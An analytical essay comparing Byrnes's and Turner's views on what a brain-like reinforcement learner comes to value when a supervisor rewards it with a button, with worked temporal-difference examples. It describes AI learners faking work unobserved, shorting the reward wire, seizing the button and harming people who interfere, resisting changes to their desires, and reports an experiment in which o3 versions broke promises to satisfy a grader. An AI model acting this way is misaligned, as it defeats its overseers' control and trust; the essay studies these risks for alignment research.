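# Which learned concept absorbs value when a supervisor presses a reward button

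## The learner, the button and the things that could come to be valued

Reinforcement learning methods score a machine's actions with a number called the reward, then change the machine so that it does more of whatever brought high rewards. A program usually calculates the reward, but a supervisor could instead watch the machine and press a button to send a positive reward when she likes what she sees. Suppose the machine learns from reward in roughly the way a brain does, so that it ends up with something like desires. Just before each reward, the machine finishes its task, the supervisor looks pleased, her hand moves and the button goes down. The question is which of these the machine comes to want.

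People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to want what their makers intend, disagree about what an AI trained with a reward button would come to value. Byrnes (2025), in *Reward button alignment*, imagines a reward function wired to a physical button on a wall, and concludes that the AI will generally want the person to press the button. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, considers a nearly identical case, in which a human presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a trash can, but expects the AI to care about putting trash away. Byrnes thinks that controlling a powerful AI with such a button is a terrible plan, but he works through it because people will be tempted to try it and because it helps clarify unresolved disputes.

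A brain-like learner is a hypothetical AI that learns a model of the world, uses it to plan, and learns from reward which plans are good. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes calls it "brain-like AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and describes it as a yet-to-be-invented variation on known methods.

### How the learner works

The builders write the reward function by hand. In the button case, it is a very short program that outputs a positive number when the button is pressed and zero otherwise. The learner has to acquire most of the rest.

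The learner has a world model that represents and predicts its surroundings, including other agents and possibly the learner itself. The model improves by predicting the next sensory input and correcting its errors, which requires no reward. Its variables are learned concepts, such as "the trash is in the bin" or "she is pressing the button". A planner combines these concepts into thoughts about what the learner might do and what would follow. A learned value function then rates each thought as good or bad. A thought persists and goes on to control behaviour if its rating is high, and is otherwise replaced by another.

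Two kinds of learning happen side by side, and Byrnes gives an example of each. Someone who hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala gains a new belief, but their desires stay the same. Someone who tries a new activity and finds it very pleasant gains a new desire. Credit assignment causes the second kind of change by raising or lowering the value of some concepts and leaving others alone.

The design follows Byrnes's view of the brain, in which a large part learns during life and a smaller, mostly inborn part supplies the rewards. This view is contested, though Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses the same division.

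The learner can want only what it has a concept of, because its value function takes active concepts as input. For example, a learner that knows nothing of electricity cannot want the current in a wire, even if every reward it has ever had came through that current. The credit goes to whatever concepts it does have. Byrnes therefore recommends that the supervisor start pressing the button only once the learner understands the world fairly well, for instance after it has watched many videos in a sealed-off training environment.

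The other consequence is less obvious. When the learner chooses between plans, the current value function does the rating, and the reward function has no part in it. The reward function responds to the button, and a thought about tomorrow's press does not push the button down today. The learner may therefore predict, quite correctly, that some act it has never tried would bring a great deal of reward, and be unmoved by the prediction. Byrnes compares the button to an addictive drug. People become addicted by taking a drug, and hearing that it exists does not have that effect. In the same way, it is not enough to tell the learner about the button; it needs a few actual presses, which change the value function, which then shapes its plans. (A reward function could in principle respond to thoughts as well as to outside events, and Byrnes thinks that human compassion works like this. A button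 on a wall does not.)

Turner quotes a standard textbook definition of reinforcement learning as learning to maximize a numerical reward signal, and objects that reward reshapes the agent but need not become something the agent aims at. In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx described the same tension as two demands on any theory of reward in natural agents: reward should be simple enough to be an innate teaching signal, and it should also be what the agent is trying to achieve. A brain-like learner divides these roles between reward, which teaches the agent, and learned value, which guides it. This leaves open whether learned value might end up attached to a concept of reward.

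### How a reward changes value

The usual account of how a value function improves is temporal-difference learning, which moves each estimate towards the one that follows it. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*, explain it with a drive home from work. The driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip. Five minutes later, at the car, the driver sees that it is raining and raises the estimate for the whole trip to 40 minutes. Temporal-difference learning moves the original estimate towards 40 straight away, rather than waiting until the driver gets home to correct it using the actual time of 43 minutes.

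In symbols, with V for value:

prediction error = reward + γ × V(next) − V(now)

Here V(now) is the learner's estimate for the present situation, and V(next) is its estimate for the next one. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner then adds a fraction of the error to V(now), and the step size α sets that fraction.

Suppose the task is finished, the supervisor's hand moves, and a reward of 1 arrives, with γ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and every value starting at 0. On the first round, the error for the moving hand is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so its value rises to 0.5. The finished task's value stays at 0, because no reward came with the step from task to hand and the hand's value was still 0. On the second round, the error for the finished task is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so its value rises to 0.225, and value has moved one step back from the reward. With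 enough repetition, the hand's value approaches 1, the finished task's value approaches 0.9, and the errors approach 0.

Something like this error seems to occur in real brains. In *Big picture of phasic dopamine* (2021), Byrnes recounts Wolfram Schultz's recordings from the dopamine neurons of monkeys. Unexpected juice produced a burst of dopamine. Once the monkeys had learned that a flash of light preceded the juice, the burst came at the flash rather than at the juice. When Schultz then left out the juice, dopamine dipped below its normal level when the juice was due. The simple rule fits these recordings well but not perfectly. During training, the response to the light grows faster than the response to the juice fades, whereas under the rule the two would change at the same rate.

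The rule as stated applies to whole moments, and the arithmetic above treated "the hand moves" as one item. But a learner with a rich world model has many concepts active at that moment, including the supervisor's arm and face, the button, the trash now in the bin, and perhaps the expectation of reward. The prediction error determines the size of the correction but not, by itself, how the concepts share it. Concepts active earlier can also receive credit through an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent activity. A cue that appears after others already predict the reward gains little value, an effect psychologists call blocking.

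Temporal-difference learning also works without a world model. A model-free learner stores a value for each action and repeats actions that were rewarded before, while a model-based learner predicts the outcome of each action and evaluates that outcome. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) links this contrast to an older one in psychology between habits and goal-directed action. In the standard test for the older distinction, an experimenter trains an animal to press a lever for food, makes that food unpalatable, and then gives the animal access to the lever again without delivering any food. An animal that was pressing to get the food presses less from the start, while one that was pressing out of habit carries on. People show both patterns. In one experiment that Dolan and Dayan review, subjects with little training adjusted when the outcome lost its value, but subjects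 with extensive training did not.

A brain-like learner combines features of both types. It learns its values from experience, but it attaches them to concepts, and its planner can look for new routes to whatever has value. Byrnes points out that one delicious restaurant meal is enough for him to book a table later and work out which bus to take during road construction, without first being rewarded for the bus ride.

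Turner and Byrnes may disagree partly because they have different kinds of learner in mind. In 2023 Turner added a note to his essay saying that it addresses model-free methods, although he suggests in the essay that its main lessons carry over to other kinds. Byrnes writes about model-based learners throughout. The question of what a learner wants also does not apply to one that picks up trash purely from habit, because it does not want a clean floor, a button press or anything else.

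### From the finished task to the reward

Turner's trash-collecting AI makes a convenient running case. Between its work and its reward there is a fixed chain of events:

task finished → supervisor judges it good and shows it → hand moves → button goes down → current flows → reward registers

The trash lands in the bin. The supervisor sees it, decides the job was done well, smiles, and presses the button. Current runs through the wire in the wall, and the reward function sends a number to the learner. In Byrnes's main set-up, the learner watches the press on a video feed. He also considers a hidden press, in which the humans pause the learner while they decide on a score and restart it as the reward arrives. The learner then doesn't perceive the middle of this sequence, though a clever learner might still infer it.

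Five things along this chain could come to have value, and each needs a concept in the world model.

The task is the work itself getting done, which here means trash ending up in the bin whether or not anybody looks. Approval is the supervisor being pleased with the work. It includes both what she thinks and what her face shows, and a learner could in principle value one without the other. The act of pressing is the event of the supervisor pressing the button. The button as an object is the thing on the wall and its being down, whatever pushed it. The reward signal is the number that the reward function sends to the learner. To value it, the learner needs a concept of the number or of what receiving it is like from the inside, so its world model must include itself. Pursuing the signal itself, for example by triggering it directly, is known as wireheading. The current in the wire could in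 theory be a sixth candidate, but a learner watching a room can't see it.

As long as the chain holds, a learner that values any one of the five has reason to put trash in the bin, so its behaviour in training gives little evidence of which one it values. The same difficulty already arises with language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies models whose training relies on a grader, an automated process that scores outputs. It notes that a model pursuing the grader's verdict behaves identically to one pursuing the intended objective whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

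### Wanting as an end and wanting as a means

A learner that values only the press will still put trash away every day, because it expects a press to follow. It wants the clean floor as a means to the press. Wanting the clean floor as an end would mean wanting it for its own sake.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held kind of theory ties desire to action. In its more careful version, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Without the condition about belief, a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter, and a learner with a mere habit of filling bins would count as wanting full bins. On Timothy Schroeder's rival theory, to desire something is to use one's representation of it to drive reward-based learning. In a brain-like learner, the two theories give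 similar answers. Once the moving hand was worth 0.5 in the example above, the concept of it could steer plans, and it also raised the value of the finished task.

Byrnes quotes at length a thought experiment from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI cares about a button purely as an end in itself. The AI's final goal is that nobody ever press a certain red button. The button could be made of Play-Doh and connected to nothing, since the AI cares about the pressing and not about any effect of it. Byrnes comments that the passage is dated, because people in the field now seldom talk of simply giving an AI a final goal. A trained learner instead has whatever its history of rewards has left in the value function.

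The value function stores how much a concept is worth, but not why. The finished task gained its value of 0.225 entirely because pressing followed, but that value is now attached to the task itself. If the supervisor leaves permanently and the learner knows it, finished tasks will still attract it a little. After one unrewarded task, the error is −0.225 and the value drops to about 0.11; after a few more, it is close to zero. A usable test must therefore refer to a particular time. A learner wants something as an end at that time to the extent that it would still choose that thing while expecting nothing later in the chain to follow. Whether the preference survives repeated experience is a separate question, and often the more important one.

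A learner can also seek reward as a means to something else it values. Højmark and colleagues distinguish terminal reward-seekers, which treat reward or the grader's approval as an end, from instrumental ones, which pursue it to protect something else, such as their freedom from modification. A learner that cared only about clean floors might work hard for presses so that its supervisor would not modify it. While she was watching, it would look just like a learner that cared about presses.

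### Situations that pull the candidates apart

Finding out what a learner values requires breaking the chain somewhere. The table below shows five places to break it. Its entries apply to a learner that values only one candidate for its own sake and predicts the consequences correctly, in a setting where faking the work is easier than doing it.

| Situation | Values the task | Values approval | Values the act of pressing | Values the button as an object | Values the reward signal |
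|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can hide the trash under a rug; the supervisor will notice nothing, smile and press | Does the real work | Fakes it, unless her being right matters too | Fakes it | Fakes it | Fakes it |
| It can work for someone who smiles and never presses, or for someone who presses with a blank face | Either will do | Picks the smile | Picks the press | Picks the press | Picks the press |
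| It can build a robot that presses the wired button all day, with no supervisor present | Not interested | Not interested | Builds it only if a robot's press counts as pressing | Builds it | Builds it |
| It can get the supervisor to press an identical button with no wire behind it | Not interested | Not interested | Does so if any press counts | Does so if any such button counts | Not interested |
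| It can short the wire behind the wall, so that reward registers with no press | Not interested | Not interested | Not interested | Not interested | Shorts the wire |

Several cells contain an "if" because training with a single supervisor and a single button doesn't determine how broad the learned concepts are. "She presses the button" might be a concept about this woman, about people, or about anything that pushes, and "the button" might mean one object or a type. Byrnes writes that an AI that wanted presses and had gained power might force people to press over and over, or drug them so that they want to. It might also be content with a robot pressing the button, or build extra buttons with a connection back to itself. He does not choose between these because, he says, it is always hard to predict how a learned function will generalize to situations unlike its training.

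Turner's test makes coarser distinctions. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward, even if it has no explicit representation of reward. By this standard, a learner that values the press is a reward optimizer in any room where pressing and reward go together, because it would fake the work to get the button pressed. But it would not short the wire behind the wall. Turner denies that training tends to produce reward optimizers, while Byrnes predicts a learner that craves presses, so they disagree about whether the learner would fake the work but may agree about whether it would short the wire.

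The table gives the learner's first choices, which later rewards can change. Byrnes describes a learner that picks a plan using its current world model and value function, then updates the value function to match the reward it received. In a reply to a reader, he imagines a learner that wants other red buttons pressed, gets its way, and receives no reward. By the temporal-difference rule, the unwired buttons should then lose their appeal. Some choices prevent this correction, either because they are irreversible, as when the learner modifies itself, or because the learner avoids the experience that would have changed it, like people who never try an addictive drug.

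Højmark and colleagues have tested a version of the faked-work row on real systems. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on one of two sets of synthetic documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set said the reverse. Each copy then got a coding job that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%. These are language models, not brain-like learners. The experiment also separates only what the developers want from what the grader rewards, and its definition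 of reward-seeking covers the grader, the reward signal and the whole process of oversight alike.

The researchers trained the beliefs into the model rather than just stating them in the prompt, partly because a capable model may recognize a stated preference as a test and act on what it thinks the tester wants. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 did this and submitted the code the user would like. A brain-like learner that knew about the button, and knew that people were curious what it would do with it, could make any row of the table unreliable in the same way.

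## The view that value goes to the visible press

In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes predicts that a learner which can watch the supervisor press the button will come to want her to press it. He argues that the press is an event in the outside world that is hard to overlook, and that it happens immediately before every reward, because the reward function responds to nothing else. Credit assignment raises the value of whatever the learner has in mind when reward arrives, so the press gains value.

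Each of the other candidates has a handicap. The trash may have been in the bin for a minute before the supervisor reaches the button. Any single task also comes before only some rewards, since she may use the same button tomorrow to reward washing-up. Her approval is partly inside her head, where the learner can't observe it. The reward signal can't be an advance sign of reward, because it has already arrived by the time the learner could notice it. Byrnes's conclusion depends on how large these handicaps are, and he doesn't quantify them.

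He agrees with the common view that it is hard to give a trained AI the particular desire its makers intend, but he regards the button as the easy version of the problem. No single visible event marks when an AI has been helpful, so credit assignment has much less to attach value to when the intended desire is to be helpful. He also simplifies the problem by assuming that security around the button, and around the people who might press it, is good enough that the learner's only workable way to get presses is to earn them.

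Byrnes claims only that a builder who follows certain instructions can deliberately produce an AI that wants the button pressed. When a reader asked how this fits with Turner's trash-collecting AI, Byrnes answered that he and Turner are both right, as Turner denies that an AI is bound to want the press. Byrnes expects a different result from his alternative set-up, which hides the press from the learner.

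### The cookie machine

Byrnes also argues both sides of the question in a 2025 dialogue between an AI optimist and an AI pessimist. The pessimist describes a machine that gives out a delicious cookie whenever some arbitrary thing happens, such as a wispy cloud appearing overhead. Someone who uses the machine wants the cookies and does not grow fond of clouds. If she could break into the machine with no downside, she would take the cookies and stop looking at the sky.

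The pessimist offers this as a reason to expect an AI to grab its reward button. The optimist eventually accepts that conclusion for a learner that can see someone conspicuously pressing the button, but gives a more limited explanation. The cookie is conspicuous, comes just before the pleasure and reliably predicts it, so it gets most of the credit and the cloud gets very little. In the button case, the finished task corresponds to the cloud and the press to the cookie. The story doesn't support the idea that the learner wants reward itself, since the woman at the machine wants something she can see and hold.

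The cookie example is a little too persuasive. The woman has eaten cookies all her life, so by the time she meets the machine, the cookie already predicts the pleasure, and blocking alone would keep the cloud from gaining much value. The learner has no such history with the button. The woman also does nothing to cause the cloud, whereas the learner puts the trash away itself and is thinking about its own actions as it does so. The supervisor can remove the first difference by pressing the button several times before assigning any work. Byrnes proposes roughly this order, with the supervisor getting the learner hooked before offering it deals.

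### What the supervisor has to do

Byrnes sets five conditions. One is that the learner must experience some actual presses, though he thinks a few will do. This surprises people who know AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and needed millions of rewards to become good at it. Byrnes replies that needing so many rewards is a limitation of AlphaZero, not of reinforcement learning in general. People did not need millions of attempts to reach the moon. They expected getting there to bring good things, such as status and secure jobs, and they worked out how to do it. In a brain-like learner, skill can also come from the world model and the planner, so the presses only have to establish what is worth pursuing.

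That seems right about the strength of the desire. It's less clear that a few presses, all by one woman on one button, would determine how broad the desired concept is.

The learner must also see the press. Otherwise the concept of the supervisor pressing the button may not be active when the reward arrives, in which case another concept will absorb the value. For the same reason, the presses should begin only after the learner understands the world well. A learner with no concept of a person doing something on purpose might attach value to a patch of moving colour instead.

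Other sources of reward must be weak or absent. Builders might want to include a curiosity drive, which rewards the learner for discovering new things. Byrnes would either keep any such drive much less rewarding than the button, so that it can't outweigh the button, or turn it off and reset the value function to zero before the first press. He says the reset need not ruin the learner's abilities. This fits his design, in which the world model keeps its knowledge when the values are gone.

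Finally, the supervisor needs a record of pressing when she said she would. This gives the learner grounds to believe that its work will lead to a press, though it does little to make the press more attractive. Without that belief, a learner could crave presses and still ignore its instructions. In the passage of *Superintelligence* that Byrnes quotes, Bostrom lists doubts such an AI might reasonably have: the operator might have a change of heart, demand more than before, or not notice that the job is done. If those risks look larger than the risks of seizing the reward mechanism, the AI has reason to seize it.

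### Wanting her to press, and working for it

Byrnes predicts that the learner will want the supervisor to press the button, which he distinguishes from wanting reward. He compares the learner to a hungry person, who wants to eat. Eating brings that person reward, as the press does for the learner, but nobody would call wanting to eat wireheading. Byrnes wonders whether he caused confusion by writing "reward button" instead of "big red button". He thinks the learner probably wouldn't also want reward itself under his conditions, but he can't rule it out.

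The work is then a means to the button press. Someone who walks upstairs to fetch a sweater knows they don't value the climb for its own sake. Byrnes thinks that at least some model-based learners can likewise know that their actions are only a means, and that model-free learners cannot. His plan deliberately sets up this means-to-an-end motivation for following instructions.

In his main example, he gives the AI a bank account holding $100,000 and promises a press if he can later withdraw $1 billion from it. After the withdrawal, he will wait a year before pressing while he looks for law-breaking or other misconduct, and he alone decides what counts. He needs to hire competent lawyers and accountants, but he doesn't have to understand how the AI made the money. The AI in this example has no objection to fraud. It stays honest because it expects that he would discover any fraud and withhold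 the press.

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, illustrates the weakness with a hungry dog. Hunger makes a dog more responsive to food, so it may do more of what the trainer asks, but only while it thinks obedience is the best way to get the food. If the trainer can't see the dog, or there is spilled food nearby, hunger makes the dog less helpful.

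Another reader asked Byrnes how his ideas fit with animal training, in which trainers usually have to reward a series of rough approximations before the animal performs the trick. He replied that trainers do this because dogs don't understand English. If a dog understood that it would get a treat for walking on its hind legs, it would simply try to do it, and he said an AI will understand such offers.

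The reply also bears on which concept gains value. When a trainer teaches a dog a trick by degrees, the trick repeatedly comes before reward. A learner that accepts an offer may never have done the job before, so the job has no history of reward and its appeal comes almost entirely from the expected press. Turner's case is closer to the dog's because his AI gets a reward each time it puts trash away. Under the temporal-difference rule, the value of the finished task would climb towards 0.9 in the earlier example, not far below that of the press itself. Byrnes's description of the work as a mere means is therefore most convincing for one-off jobs. A job that the learner repeats every day will acquire some value of its own, at least as long as presses keep following it.

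### Addicts who wish they were not

Byrnes's favourite comparison is with addictive drugs, but one reader used it to argue against him. Addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, and a clever learner might also come to see its craving for presses as foreign to its other goals and try to remove it.

Byrnes answers that people want to quit a drug because their other innate drives give them many preferences that compete with it. His instructions remove those competing preferences. He likens the result to clinical depression, in which favourite music, popularity and satisfying one's curiosity all lose their appeal. If the button is then strongly motivating, no other preference opposes it.

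This answers the objection for the learner he describes, but the answer depends heavily on the condition about rival drives. A company that wanted an inventive AI might well leave curiosity switched on, which would give the learner a drive that competes with its desire for button presses. Resetting the value function once also doesn't keep it empty, because the learner will acquire new values as it works for presses, and some of those could become rivals too.

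Another reader thought the comparison with addiction understates the danger. Addiction tends to make people less capable, which limits the harm they can do, but an AI rewarded for doing difficult work well could become more capable as its craving grew.

### Odd relatives of the press

The reader who mentioned addicts also doubted that a learner would keep wanting the press itself as it became more intelligent. A short history of presses is consistent with other goals too. The learner might want the state of mind that presses produce, or a more extreme version of it that no press has ever caused. It might want the world to resemble whatever ideas tended to be in its mind when the button was pressed.

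Byrnes thinks the reader is imagining an AI that its makers train, freeze and then deploy. His learner never stops learning, so any odd idea of what is good that it picked up from its early presses should lose its appeal, just as the unwired red buttons did. He thinks the learner would need only a few disappointments to work out what it likes.

Suppose that the value of a moment is the sum of the values of the concepts active in it, that each active concept's value changes by half the prediction error, and that nothing of value follows. A broad concept, "a red button goes down", has received all the credit so far and has a value of 1. A narrower one, "the button on this wall goes down", has a value of 0. The learner then gets someone to press a red button with no wire behind it. It expects 1 and receives 0, so the error is −1 and the broad concept falls to 0.5. Next the supervisor presses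 the real button, which activates both concepts. The learner expects 0.5 and receives 1, so each concept rises by 0.25, leaving the broad one at 0.75 and the narrow one at 0.25.

| After this many rounds of one decoy press and one real press | "A red button goes down" | "The button on this wall goes down" | Value of a decoy press | Value of a real press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
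| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 1 |

The decoy loses a quarter of its remaining appeal each round, while the real press keeps all of its value. This supports Byrnes, but the decoy's decline may stop early. After one round the learner already prefers the real button, and if that button is always available, the learner has no reason to try a decoy again. The broad concept then stays at 0.75 and could still guide the learner later, when the real button is out of reach.

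### Sub-goals that used to help

Another reader liked the proposal but raised a doubt that the calculation doesn't settle. The learner will use many intermediate signs to judge whether a plan leads to presses, such as the supervisor walking towards the button, or the learner gaining useful knowledge or resources. The reader asked whether the value function only estimates how many presses a plan will bring, or also assigns value to these signs themselves. If it does both, a learner that reflects on its own desires might endorse all of them, not just the desire for the press. Byrnes replied to a different point in the comment but not to this one.

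His account of human motivation suggests that the reader is right about the mechanism. When he first had a smartphone, he took it out of his pocket to check Twitter. After a while he was taking it out with no idea why, because credit assignment had attached value to the act itself. He doubts that the brain makes any deep distinction between what it values as a means and what it values as an end.

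Disappointment is a partial answer here too, since a sub-goal that stops leading to presses should lose its value, as the decoy did. But knowledge and resources hardly ever stop being useful, so the learner has few chances to unlearn the value it gives them. As long as they lead to presses, and the value function accurately estimates how many, valuing them as well doesn't change what the learner does. It would matter if the learner could have the resources without the presses, for instance after escaping from the laboratory. So I wouldn't expect the learner to desire only presses, but that desire could still easily dominate.

 

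### Where disappointment stops correcting the learner

The reply from continual learning requires the learner to go through experiences that change its desires, but the learner may avoid them, just as some people never try an addictive drug. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration" and expects capable AIs to do it too. Someone campaigning for nuclear disarmament would turn down a meditation workshop that would leave them content with the world as it is, because the campaign would then fail. An AI with plans for the distant future has the same reason to protect its present desires. It could also protect them in ways that people can't, such as slowing the rate at which its desires change or building a successor that updates differently.

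Byrnes treats this as a very strong default rather than a certainty, because people often welcome the way their desires change with age. But it is in tension with his reply to the reader. If the learner tries enough decoys while it is still naive, disappointment leaves it wanting the real press, and its later caution preserves that desire. If foresight comes first, the same caution could preserve a desire for something odd that is only related to the press. The desires a learner locks in may depend on the order in which it acquired them, and perhaps even on the random numbers that started its training.

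Disappointment also requires that reward come from outside the learner's own guesses. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) simulated agents that learn from a caregiver's social rewards and then have to act without the caregiver. Some agents had an internal model, trained on the caregiver's feedback, that generated rewards once the caregiver was gone, and this kept them from unlearning their socialized behaviour. Byrnes's reply depends on that unlearning. A learner with a similar model of the supervisor's presses might go on finding a decoy rewarding. Fear of spiders can persist in people for a related reason. The thought of a spider is enough to trigger alarm, so thousands of harmless spiders may not correct the fear. A reward function that responds only to a button on a wall avoids this problem, which makes Byrnes's reply stronger for his learner than it would be for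 a person.

Some substitutes do deliver reward. The learner might, for example, build its own button and connect it properly to its reward channel. Pressing that button would not produce a negative prediction error, so the button would keep its value or gain more. Experience therefore lowers the value of only those substitutes that fail to deliver reward. In the laboratory, only the supervisor's press delivers reward, because physical security and cybersecurity keep everything else out of reach. Byrnes doesn't expect those defences to hold against a superintelligent learner, and he calls the scheme a terrible plan because such a learner would want to seize the button and wipe out anyone who might interfere with it.

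## The view that value goes to the task

A learner that cared about trash rather than button presses would have little reason to seize the button, and Turner expects a learner close to this one. As the AI in *Reward is not the optimization target* puts trash in the can, it is probably thinking about where the trash is, how to pick it up, and where the can is. Turner claims that reward strengthens these thoughts, rather than creating thoughts about reward and strengthening those.

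Turner replaces the word "reward", which suggests pleasure, with "cognition-updater", meaning something that changes how the AI thinks. The AI might later work out that the button triggers these updates and consider pressing it. Pressing it would make the AI more likely to press it again. Turner can't see why the AI would want that, since nothing in its history has strengthened thoughts about getting updates.

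He also gives a human example, in which someone goes out for pizza with friends, takes a bite, and the taste produces reward. Credit goes to thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and to the routine for taking out a wallet. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would get credit too, and the person would become a little more inclined to pursue reward for its own sake.

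The prediction about trash depends on a guess about what the AI has in mind when the reward comes. The guess is plausible while the robot is gripping a crisp packet, but less so a few seconds later, when it has dropped the packet and is watching a hand move towards a button.

### Blue walls and red objects

An obvious objection is that the AI might think, early in training, "if putting trash away leads to reward, then grab the trash", and that reward would strengthen this thought until the AI cared about reward. Turner responds by imagining that the AI works in a blue room. It might equally think "if putting trash away leads to the wall being blue, then grab the trash", and reward would strengthen that thought too. Nobody expects this to produce an AI obsessed with blue walls, so he asks why the thought about reward should be treated differently.

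This argument works well against the idea that thoughts about reward come automatically, but less well against the idea that thoughts about the button press do. The wall is blue whatever the robot does, so its color doesn't help predict when reward is coming. The supervisor's hand goes to the button only when reward is on its way, so a learner that is always trying to predict what happens next has reason to notice the hand but not the wall's color.

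People also argue that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it must produce agents that want reward. Turner thinks the same reasoning would wrongly predict that people aim at genetic fitness, because evolution selected for it. He also argues that if an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward equally selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects.

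That puts the two concepts on equal terms, but it doesn't favour the task. The button press correlates with reward at least as closely as the trash does. Højmark and colleagues mention a well-known case in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead, without coming to value either reward or coins.

A more technical form of the selection argument rests on proofs that certain algorithms eventually find the best possible policy for their reward function. One of them, value iteration, stores a value for every situation and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to those that lead to it. If a drug on the far side of the world is rewarding enough, its value eventually spreads to whatever situation the agent is in, and the agent goes to get it. Turner replies that these guarantees don't carry over to the real world, because a robot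 that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

### A reason to leave the button alone

Turner also argues that a learner that already values the task will avoid pressing the button. If it wants trash put away, it can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about presses instead. It would then put away less trash, so it declines to press. Turner suspects this is why people usually don't wirehead. People who care about their dogs, for example, don't want to become people who don't. Byrnes's disarmament campaigner turns down the meditation workshop for the same reason.

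The argument explains how the task could keep value it already has, but not how it got that value. It also applies only to presses the learner would make itself. During training, the supervisor keeps pressing the button after every job. If those presses gradually move value from the trash to her hand, the learner can prevent this only by working badly on purpose or by stopping her.

Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, concludes in a footnote that the AI would probably still want control of the button, so that nobody could change its values. Pope calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking, but the supervisor would lose control of the button in either case.

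Turner doesn't think refusal is guaranteed. An AI that hit the button by accident early in training would be more likely to hit it again, so he advises keeping the button out of its reach until it can foresee the effects. He also expects intelligent agents to develop some weaker, secondary interest in reward, as people do. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. This seems to conflict with his definition of a reward optimizer, which uses almost the same choice as its example. But he says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signals, so the two choices may not be equivalent.

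### Which learners the argument fits

In a 2023 note, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which let an agent act, record what it did in each situation, and then make the actions that led to high reward more likely. He had already corrected the essay in November 2022, withdrawing its general claim that reward in these methods reinforces the computations that came before it. He now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

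This difference matters for the button because watching a hand move isn't an action. REINFORCE can't make a robot value the sight of the press, since it only adjusts what the robot does in a given situation, such as when trash is in view. (PPO normally trains a value estimate as well, but uses it to set the size of the updates, not to choose actions.) A brain-like learner can also come to value things it is merely watching. The same hundred presses could therefore train a REINFORCE robot to grab trash and a brain-like robot to want the press itself.

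One critic of Turner pointed out that even a model-free method can produce a network that adapts when the source of reward changes. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, and only the left one pays. A simple network that takes no input learns to choose left. If the experimenter switches the payoff to the right lever, the network keeps choosing left until further training slowly changes its behavior. A network trained by the same method, with occasional switches, can adapt without further training if it has a memory and receives its past rewards as input. After a switch, it tries the left lever perhaps five times, gets nothing, and moves to the right one, even though its weights are frozen. A trash robot that can see the button has this kind of input. If the supervisor stopped rewarding trash collection and started rewarding clean dishes, a robot with a memory might respond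 to the change in button presses by switching to dishes.

The same critic objected that learners which plan explicitly over reward are an exception. AlphaZero chooses moves by searching possible continuations of the game and using a network to judge the positions it reaches. The critic argued that with enough search, errors in those judgments stop mattering and the program plays for the actual reward. Programs that search this way will give up pieces or territory when they are ahead, because their reward depends only on whether they win.

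Turner concedes that a system does optimize reward if most of its power comes from explicit search on an explicit reward criterion. His example is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-maximizing agent, but he doesn't regard it as a guide to anything that real training produces. He doesn't count AlphaZero as such a system. Its search relies on a judgment of positions learned from past rewards, so the whole system may be pursuing something that used to accompany reward, such as winning.

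Board games can't settle this because winning and reward are the same event in AlphaZero's model of Go. The brain-like learner is an easier case because its planner uses the learned value function, so the exception doesn't apply. If the builders instead let the planner run the reward function on imagined futures, futures in which the button is pressed would score highest. The learner would then plan for the button from the start, regardless of what it had been thinking about when it picked up the trash.

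### How both accounts could be true

Byrnes sees no conflict between the two accounts. Turner denies that wanting the button press is inevitable, and Byrnes says only that someone who follows his instructions can create that desire.

This reasoning is valid, but it omits the most ordinary case, in which nobody has tried to make the learner crave button presses or to hide them from it. Suppose a brain-like learner collects trash in a room where the button is in plain view. Byrnes's account of credit assignment implies that the press will get much of the value. Turner's essay implies that the trash will, though he doesn't say whether his AI can see the person pressing the button. The type of learner can't fully explain this difference, because Turner thinks the essay's lesson applies beyond model-free methods.

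The reader who had asked Byrnes about Turner's essay concluded that a learner that values the task itself would be safer than one that works for a reward. Byrnes agreed that this would be much better, other things equal, but he thinks it is harder to achieve than the reader, or probably Turner, supposes.

### Hiding the press

Byrnes describes an alternative arrangement in the same dialogue as the cookie machine. After the learner writes and sends an email, the humans sometimes pause the learner, read the email and choose a score. Then they restart the learner and send the reward directly into it. The humans may take an hour to read the email, but the learner doesn't experience that time or see a hand moving to a button or a disapproving face. Byrnes writes that sending a good email just feels satisfying to the learner, as swallowing food does to a hungry person.

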